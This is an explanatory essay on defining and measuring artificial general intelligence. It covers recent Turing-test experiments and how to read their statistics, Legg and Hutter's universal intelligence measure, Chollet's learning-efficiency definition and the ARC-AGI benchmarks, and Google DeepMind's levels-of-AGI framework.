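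Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a player was human, and judges who chose a player for that reason were often right. Judges in 1991 used much the same cue when they doubted that the Shakespeare expert was human, and they were wrong. By 2025, however, a machine had to hide most of its knowledge to pass as human.

Judges in Finland made a similar mistake about style. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse than models had done in English, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. Judges relied on wording and grammar in about a third of their judgements, often treating colloquial Finnish as proof that the writer was human, and when they did so they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they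 probed for known limits of language models.

### What a pass means in numbers

Suppose, for example, that judges choose the machine as the human in 56 of 100 three-party games. The standard error of this share is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or about 0.05. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about 46% to 66%. This includes the 50% expected if judges were guessing, but it also includes true rates such as 47% and 62%, so the result does not prove that the machine and the people were equally convincing.

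A careless experimenter could help a machine pass by running too few games. If judges choose the machine as the human in 7 of 20 games (35%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 56%. This includes 50%, so on a naive reading the machine passes. The same rate over 200 games would give an interval of about 28% to 42%, and the machine would fail because the interval excludes 50%.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that a Turing test requires experimenters to show that there is no difference between machine and human, whereas experimenters normally try to show that a difference exists. They can fail to find a difference simply because the judges were inattentive or the sample was small. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check whether their judges were attentive. The judges chose ELIZA as the human significantly less than half the time,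 so they were paying enough attention to recognise a bad imitation.

This check rules out the worst case, but judges who can spot ELIZA might still miss a subtler difference. To show that a machine is about as convincing as a person, an experimenter would have to choose a range beforehand, say 45% to 55%, and get a confidence interval that fits inside it. That would take nearly 400 games even if the judges split exactly evenly.

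LLaMa's overall 56% also averages two different results. Students chose it 45% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance, while online participants chose it 65% of the time, which was significantly above chance.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more than half the time in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on failing to find a difference. This also means that it was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) argues that a machine should never beat people at being human, and that if one does, the experiment is flawed. The paper makes this objection to the 54% score in the two-party study, where it is weak because real people scored 67%. The objection is stronger against GPT-4.5's 73%, which came from a direct comparison with people.

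Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each player with their own idea of a human, and some real people fit that idea better than others. If two people played each other, one of them might win most of the time too. This seems reasonable, but it means that the score partly measures what the judges believe about people, and that the real players might have done better if told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old.

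### Tests that machines failed

Not every recent experiment has ended in a pass. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which appeared two months before Jones and Bergen's three-party preprint, reports that GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-party game with no time limit, and concludes that earlier announcements of a pass were premature. Rahimov and colleagues report that judges identified the model as the machine 97% of the time in an untimed game that Diane Proudfoot helped to run.

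Rahimov and colleagues tested how much the setting alone could change the result. Online workers chatted with a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the test. In the simple version, the judge talked to one partner for two minutes. In the stricter version, the judge talked to the model and a person side by side for five minutes, both humans had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and both earned a bonus if the judge was right. When the model had a persona prompt, judges identified it in 44% of the simple games (18 of 41) and 71% of the stricter ones (22 of 31).

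The experiment shows that a machine can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. But several things changed between the tests, so it is unclear whether the second chat window, the extra time or the money caused the different results. The model also had about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 405 billion in the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. A good test ought to identify such a small model as a machine, and we can infer little about GPT-5 from the result.

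Their criticisms of Jones and Bergen are stronger. Participants in the three-party study earned nothing for a correct answer, switched between judging and being judged, and went through eight rounds without feedback. Only about three-quarters picked the real person over ELIZA, a program nearly sixty years old. Motivated judges might well have done better against GPT-4.5, although the fifteen-minute games suggest that more time alone would not have helped much.

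Machines also do worse when they have to speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who judged spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time. A voice carries cues of timing and intonation that typing removes. Turing's own test was typed, so a machine that fails in speech has not failed his test, but someone who takes "passing for human" literally could reasonably say that no machine has done it yet.

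### Why nobody could name the day

Brian Christian, a writer who had played one of the humans in a Loebner contest, expected the year computers first passed the test to be "a historic, epochal one". The actual result drew attention but little agreement about its importance. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* said the news sounded significant, then asked, "But how, exactly?" Under the Effective Altruism Forum post *large language models pass the turing test*, which was about the preprint, one reader would not yet say that AI had passed.

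No single moment was recognised partly because machines passed different versions of the test at different times. PARRY passed a version for psychiatrists in 1972. Goostman passed the popular 30% version in 2014, GPT-4 passed a two-party version in 2024, and GPT-4.5 passed the three-party version in 2025. Critics had good grounds for rejecting the early claims, but by 2025 the public had read more than once that a machine had passed the Turing test, and had been told each time that it hadn't really. It would have been hard to persuade people that the 2025 announcement was the one that counted.

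Many researchers had already stopped treating the test as a goal, so they had little reason to celebrate when a system passed it. Hayes and Ford argued in 1995 that the test was harming the field. One of their points, as Jones and Bergen summarise it, was that engineers judge an aeroplane by how well it flies, not by whether it could pass for a bird. In July 2023, before Jones and Bergen had published any of their experiments, *Nature* ran an article by Celeste Biever on the search for better ways to assess AI, with the headline claim that ChatGPT had broken the Turing test.

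That explanation fits researchers better than everyone else. When the paper appeared in 2026, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* still introduced the Turing test as "a major scientific benchmark". People who knew the test as the mark of a thinking machine may not have known that specialists had given it up.

### The prompt and the judges

How the models passed gave people further reasons to discount the result. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a persona prompt, which described the sort of person it should be, and 36% without one. Researchers had first tried five prompts and seven models to see which worked best, so one could argue that they deserve more credit for the pass than the model does.

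Jones and Bergen don't accept this. Every program, including ELIZA, follows instructions that someone wrote, and a language model without any would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model, leaving no prompt to object to. These are fair points, but the short prompt did describe the game and the model's task, and an intelligent player might have worked out the rest. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

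Researchers may no longer need to invent a character for a model of 2026. In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

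With only 36 games, though, the result is far from conclusive. Of the 33 judges who decided, 52% were right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 69%. Judges who could spot the machine two times out of three might have produced the same result. Segersven and Henttonen also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that their judges could recognise a bad imitation.

Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary people, and their verdict may be open to question. Rathi and colleagues say the Turing test evaluates the judge as well as the machine. They had 50 students read transcripts of earlier games, and the readers called one version of GPT-4o human 84% of the time, more often than they called the real people human. The same readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were not careless. They seem to have been wrong about how machines write, and GPT-4o benefited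 from this mistake because it had been prompted to use informal language and make spelling errors.

### From intelligence to humanlikeness

Bergen told UC San Diego that the test is "increasingly" a measure of humanlikeness, because machines already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people and raw brainpower is no longer the issue. Humanlikeness and intelligence were hard to separate in 1950, when a machine's lack of intelligence would have given it away, but now a machine may give itself away by knowing too much.

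The scores support him. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, though it surely didn't make the model twice as intelligent. GPT-4o with the short prompt did no better than ELIZA, although it could write essays and computer programs, which ELIZA could not. These results would be very strange if the test measured intelligence at all closely.

A character alone did not get ELIZA through the three-party test, in which judges picked the real person most of the time. Jones and Bergen observe that a machine can fail for superficial reasons but cannot win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the person it is up against. GPT-4.5 had to follow an open conversation, reply sensibly to whatever came up and stay in character. On James Moor's view, which treats a pass as evidence of intelligence, its pass is some evidence, but weaker than he hoped for, because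 most judges asked nothing that would have challenged a clever machine.

### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

Many AI researchers see this loss of interest as an example of the **AI effect**, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this as the rule that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The standard example is chess, which many people thought required deep intelligence until Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. After that, people commonly described the machine's play as mere calculation.

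In the case of the Turing test, the charge is that sceptics challenged machines to converse like people and then, when machines did so, said that conversation had never been the point. If sceptics may withdraw every criterion as soon as a machine meets it, no achievement can count as evidence of machine intelligence, and their position cannot be refuted.

The sceptics can reply that passing the test showed it to be a poor criterion. A driving examiner might test only parallel parking because, in his experience, learners who park well also do everything else well. If a car then arrived that parked itself perfectly but could not cross a junction, he would be foolish to give it a licence, and nobody would accuse him of cheating if he changed the test. Parking was a good sign of driving ability in people, who learn the skills together, but it stopped being one when engineers built a machine with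 only that skill.

Conversation may have been a similar sign. People who can talk fluently about any subject can generally also plan, learn from experience and handle unfamiliar situations. A language model can talk fluently without having all of these abilities, so fluent talk is now less reliable evidence of general intelligence. This reply is convincing up to a point, but a sceptic who makes it has to name an ability that the machine lacks, because just saying that it isn't *really* intelligent doesn't identify a fault in the test.

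Searle, Block, French, and Hayes and Ford all rejected or criticised the test decades before a language model passed it, so they did not move the goalposts. That charge fits people who accepted the test while machines were failing it, stopped accepting it only after one passed, and cannot say what they learned in between.

Some of the older critics made claims they should now retract. French thought the test was too hard for any machine that had not experienced the world as people do. GPT-4.5 passed even though it had learned from text and images and had no human childhood. His defenders could say that the judges didn't ask the subtle questions he had in mind, which is true of nearly all of them, but they would now have to show that such questions can distinguish a machine from a person.

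### Longer tests and expert judges

Most proposals for a better test involve more time and better judges. Jones and Bergen suggest conversations of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on the outcome in 2002, they agreed on a test much longer than five minutes. Rahimov and colleagues would also let both players use the internet.

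The evidence on these proposals is mixed. Tripling the length of the conversation made no clear difference in Jones and Bergen's replication, and the Finnish judges took far longer without doing better than chance. In the 2023 website games, people who knew more about language models or had played more often were more accurate, but in the later experiments, those who said they knew a lot about them did no better than anyone else. These people were not experts, however, and nobody gave them systematic practice. It is still not known whether trained specialists can reliably detect the best current models in a long conversation.

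Using expert judges would also go against Turing's wish for judges who were not experts on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) explains that wish as a challenge to his critics' confidence that humans are superior. More importantly, an expert may succeed for the wrong reason. A specialist who knows which phrase derails a language model can identify it as one in a minute without learning whether it is intelligent. Concluding that it is not intelligent would repeat the mistake French's islanders made about aeroplanes.

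Rahimov and colleagues try to avoid this by making both the tasks and the judges more demanding. In their "Ultimate Turing Test", players would have to interpret images and video, understand sarcasm in speech, produce original work and write working software, and the human player could be a professional in the field. A machine that matched the human at all this would have shown much more than the ability to chat. But there would then be little reason to hide who did the work, since software, for example, can be tested by running it. A machine that wrote the software in a few seconds would also fail the imitation game, because no human could work that fast.

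## General intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt

The Turing test compares a machine with a person, so a machine can fail simply by being unlike a person. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that applied equally to people, dogs, flies and software. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this phrase into an equation.

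### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter took their set-up from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards much as a dog learns from treats. An agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The environment may be a chess game, a maze or a market. Rewards suit the purpose because nobody can explain a task to a fly in words. The agent's **universal intelligence** is

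Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- **π** (pi) is the agent.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, the **reference machine**.
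- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** (sigma) means "add up", and **Υ** (upsilon) is the resulting score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 gets a mark, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

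For a toy calculation, suppose there are only three environments. Environment 1 rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, and environment 2 rewards it for alternating between two buttons. In environment 3, the agent has to give up a small reward now to get a larger one on the next turn. Real programs for these would be much longer than three bits, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short.

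| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.4) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.575. Agent B scores (1/2 × 0.4) + (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.9) = 0.513. Agent A is therefore more intelligent by this measure, because it does best in the environment with the greatest weight. Agent B earns more total reward across the three environments when they are not weighted.

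The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It excels in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and gets little reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. Their measure ignores how an agent gets its rewards, so they would accept even Ned Block's giant table of stored answers as intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

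### Why the scale gives no threshold

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. To prove that a program is the shortest one that does a job, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. So researchers can find a short program for an environment but can't generally be sure it is the shortest. If AGI began at a score of 0.5, a system's estimated score could rise from just below that threshold to above it because somebody found a shorter description of an environment.

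The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and some languages have a one-word command for something that takes a page in another. Switching machines changes all complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long programs. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program grows by ten bits keeps only about a thousandth of its weight.

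In the toy case, suppose another reference machine has a built-in command for planning ahead but needs a longer program to describe repetition, so the three environments have complexities of 3, 2 and 1. Agent A now scores 0.313 and Agent B scores 0.70, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Hutter himself helped to show how far this can go. The top scorer on the original scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that he invented. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can also come close to the bottom:

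1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Describe an environment that gives no reward ever again to an agent that starts with this action, and full reward for ever to an agent that starts with any other.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this one environment has 99% of the weight.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99.

A similar construction can give any computable agent, even one that does nothing, a score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

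One can object that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that the ones in their proofs are unnatural. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has worked out what makes a machine natural. One attempt was to weight machines by how easily they simulate each other, but no stable weighting exists. Another was to allow only machines that can easily translate programs to and from a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. The choice of machine may not matter much for a rough ranking of very different agents. But a threshold is an exact number, and the same agent's score would vary from one reasonable machine to the next.

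The scale also has no measured human score, which a definition of AGI as human-level universal intelligence would need. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but say it is hard to know how they would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

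Even the preference for simple environments can be disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 determine almost all of an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it doesn't obviously tell us which tasks should count most. Alternating between two buttons takes fewer bits to describe than medicine does, but few people would say it matters more for that reason.

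### An ideal to approximate

Legg and Hutter reply to the complaint that their measure can't be calculated by saying that they were giving a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Strictly, a sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Statisticians can't check for every possible regularity, so they check for many. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence with a hidden pattern that passed them all and so counted as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then keep improving the tests.

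They also suggest how to build such a test. A computer could generate random programs, treat each as an environment, and weight the agent's results by the length of the program. A computable measure that also counts running time could replace Kolmogorov complexity. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo had already tried on people, uses a measure of this kind to grade the difficulty of letter puzzles. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and harder puzzles score higher. Legg and Veness later looked for a practical version of the full measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They describe the full measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true score but can never show how close it is.

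Goldfeder, Wyder and their colleagues argue that the ideal is not feasible because no system with finite resources could have strong ability in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem weights all problems equally, which their measure does not do. Their measure also doesn't require an agent to excel everywhere, since any agent gets some score.

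The reply that the equation can be approximated is a good defence of it as an account of what "more intelligent" means, but that defence does not help with a contract or a law that needs a threshold. Whoever builds the approximate test must still pick a reference machine, and a closer approximation would not show where on the scale general intelligence begins.

### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted a definition of intelligence that people could use to build tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he starts by distinguishing having a skill from being able to acquire one. A person who plays chess well has shown an ability to learn, but engineers can give a machine skill at chess or fluent conversation without that ability. Chollet concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence except the ability to learn new skills across a broad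 range of tasks.

In his view, developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, with the right move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar one it has stored. Given unlimited data, the program could master any video game but would have almost no power to generalise.

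Two programs could learn the same new card game and each win 60% of their matches, Program A after 50 practice games and Program B after 50 million. They would score the same on a test of skill. If the rules then changed, A would probably recover after another few dozen games, whereas B might need millions. Chollet would call A more intelligent, provided that both started with the same knowledge. If A's programmers had built in a winning strategy, its short training would not be evidence of intelligence.

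Chollet puts this into a formula. For each task in a chosen range, a system earns

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks. When training can go in several ways, the last part is itself an average over the courses of training that reach the required skill, weighted by their probability, and failures add nothing.

**Value** is how much we care about the task, and **skill** is the level we require. The other terms compare the lengths of programs, as universal intelligence does. **Priors** are the share of the task's shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training. **Experience** is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of that solution. **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing given both the untrained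 system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is zero if the test only repeats what came up in training.

Suppose value and skill are both 1 for the two card players, priors are 0.1, and generalisation difficulty is 0.4. If A's experience is 0.3, A scores 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. If B's is 0.7, B scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, half as much for the same skill. The real gap would probably be larger, because after 50 million games B would meet fewer new situations in the test, which would lower its generalisation difficulty.

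### A human range of tasks

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who are fit for one physical activity tend to be fit for others, but the human body is useless in interstellar space or on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest route, which they did not evolve to do. Chollet therefore measures intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and for AI he chooses tasks within human experience.

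This could supply the human-level threshold that universal intelligence lacks. A machine would reach it when it turned knowledge and experience into skill as efficiently as people do, across the tasks people can learn. Chollet, however, calls general intelligence a spectrum, which depends on the range of tasks and on how efficiently the system learns them. He also says that the value of each task and the level of skill that counts as enough are subjective. His formula can't be calculated exactly either, since it relies on shortest programs, so it is more useful as a list of what a fair test must control.

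Goldfeder and colleagues find Chollet's definition inconsistent, because he admits that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. Their objection is mainly to the word "general", and their own view is close to his. They think definitions based on learning have a clear advantage over those based on performance, because one can measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

A harder objection concerns a machine that starts with the skills of every profession and never learns anything more. Chollet's formula gives it a very low score, because nothing in the test is new to it, but many people would still call it AGI. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. That seems right. Chollet would agree with part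 of this, since he does not claim that his is the one true definition.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Each task in the original version is a puzzle made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output.

In one type of task, the input shows several green outlines on a black background. In the output, the space inside every closed outline is yellow, while any outline with a gap stays empty. After seeing a few such pairs, with no written instructions, the solver gets a new input, perhaps with larger outlines or one inside another, and has to produce the output square by square.

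The design controls the terms in Chollet's formula without calculating them:

- **Priors:** the puzzles draw only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which infants are thought to have. It covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as inside and outside. Language and school learning don't help.
- **Experience:** each puzzle comes with only a few examples.
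- **Generalisation:** every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so neither the system nor its developers can prepare for them individually.

This design doesn't suit large language models. In 2019 Chollet wrote that such a test shouldn't be used on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. A model trained on much of the internet has far more, very likely including the published ARC puzzles and discussions of how to solve them. Developers can also train it on huge numbers of imitation puzzles. When such a model solves a secret puzzle from three examples, it has done something new, but those examples are a very small part of the data it has learned from. By Chollet's reasoning, we can't compare its score directly with a person's.

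### How each version fell

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for five years. In 2024 the ARC Prize, a competition that Chollet co-founded, offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, more than 1,430 teams competed, and the best score within the contest's limits on computing was 55.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored above 85% outside the contest, using far more computing power. By July 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.

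ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions to that year's contest and that the winner scored 24.03%. Commercial models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and software that a company called Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. The best systems repeatedly proposed a solution and checked it against the examples. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

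ARC Prize replaced static puzzles with unfamiliar interactive games in the third version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says the games require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out what the goal is. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early preview with six games of eight to ten levels each, in which every new level added a new mechanic. The organisers ranked systems by the number of levels they completed and broke ties in favour of the system that used fewer actions. They hoped that counting actions in the full test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn, which is close to what Chollet set out to measure in 2019.

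People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games. In its revised version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the full test in March 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best of the leading models, with a score of 0.50%. On 24 July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the test was still unsolved, but the best score had risen sixtyfold in four months.

### Drawing a line on a changing test

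If someone in May 2025 had defined AGI as a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, AGI would have arrived by July 2026. That same month, Claude Opus 5 earned no more than two-thirds of the available score on ARC-AGI-3, so anyone using the newer test as the standard would have said that AGI was still far off.

Examination boards write new papers every year, but a pass keeps its meaning because they adjust the marks for difficulty. ARC Prize instead writes a new version of its test when machines have become good at the old one, and it deliberately picks tasks they can't yet do. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that 92.5% on the second version can't be compared directly with 30.16% on the third, and no fixed percentage can serve as a threshold across versions.

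*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of harnesses, treats ARC-AGI-3 as a different environment if its description is reworded or its images are removed. Even a threshold based on one version of the benchmark would have to specify the wording of the description and whether images are included, as well as the harness.

Keeping one version of the test permanently would fix the threshold, but in the wrong place. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that the test may come to measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues more generally that nobody can define AGI without specifying the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can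 stop a system from qualifying as AGI. For example, if a definition requires 90% success, a system that can do everything except one kind of puzzle qualifies when that puzzle makes up 10% of the tasks, but not when it makes up 11%.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that a high score means AGI has arrived. In its technical report, it calls ARC-AGI-3 a benchmark "pointing toward AGI" that helps identify what is still missing. When o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI was not the same as achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. ARC Prize likewise said in September 2026 that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI, despite that model's much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3. On this view, a low score is more informative than a high one, because it shows that machines lack an ability people have, while a high score shows only that they no longer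 lack that particular ability.

Chollet suggested in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This puts the threshold at the end of the whole series of tests, which is much more plausible than a score on any one of them. It would be difficult to apply, because designers who found no such tasks might not have looked hard enough, and a new puzzle could overturn the verdict the next day. It also depends on what ordinary people find easy, so anyone using it would have to decide which people to test and whether to count tasks such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

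## General intelligence as a match for human abilities

Most definitions of AGI are based on whether a machine can do what people can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without this human standard, but Legg later helped write two frameworks at Google DeepMind that use it. The standard is attractive because people are the only agreed example of general intelligence and psychologists have tested them for more than a century. But anyone who uses it has to specify which people and which abilities to compare a machine with.

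### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine existing definitions, including the Turing test and Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, so AGI need not be conscious. They argued that it should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system should qualify on its test results even if it hasn't been deployed, and the tests should resemble tasks people value in real life. They also proposed defining stages on the way to AGI, similar to the car industry's levels of driving automation.

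Since they thought that breadth and performance both mattered, they combined the two in a grid. The examples are theirs.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
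| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (superintelligence) |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the people in the comparison. From level 2 upwards, those people are adults who have the skill being tested, so testers would compare a machine's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some.

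In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, and so classed them as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

The grid makes the term less ambiguous. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, they meant the first level, while many who disagreed meant the second or higher. If both sides say which level they mean, they may find that they agree about what the machines can do.

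### What the levels leave open

Morris and colleagues did not propose a test to go with the grid, but they listed the questions that anyone designing one would have to answer: which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

"Levels of AGI" is inconsistent about the share of cognitive tasks on which a system must reach the standard. It requires "most" tasks, and it allows a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark to count as general for practical purposes. But it also describes the required share as likely to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. If a system matches the median skilled adult on 130 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, it has passed a clear majority, but few people would call 65% a very high percentage. The system would therefore be Competent AGI under the majority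 standard but probably not under the stricter one.

Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers can add new tasks. Adding tasks makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but a system could also lose its level without having changed.

The skilled adults used for comparison are surgeons for surgery, translators for translation and chess players for chess. To be Competent across the board, a machine has to match the median practitioner in most fields. No human comes near this, since a good surgeon is usually a poor translator and an average chess player at best. If the list contains many specialised skills, "Competent AGI" therefore describes something far broader than any person. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people are generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently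 across all tasks. They use this as a reason not to demand 100%, but it could equally be a reason to choose a different comparison group.

The scheme has five grades of performance above "No AI" but only two of breadth, narrow and general. A program that handles forty kinds of office work, or one that handles everything except music, would have to be classed with either a spam filter or a true generalist. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out a scale with several levels of generality for AI agents, which gives such systems a place but requires more boundaries between levels.

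Even a narrow system's rating can depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but suspected that it was only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts that produced its best images.

### From levels to profiles

In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which starts from psychology to answer the question about tasks. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

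Testing then has three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, varied in format and difficulty, and open to checking by an independent body.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and show the ten results side by side as a **cognitive profile**.

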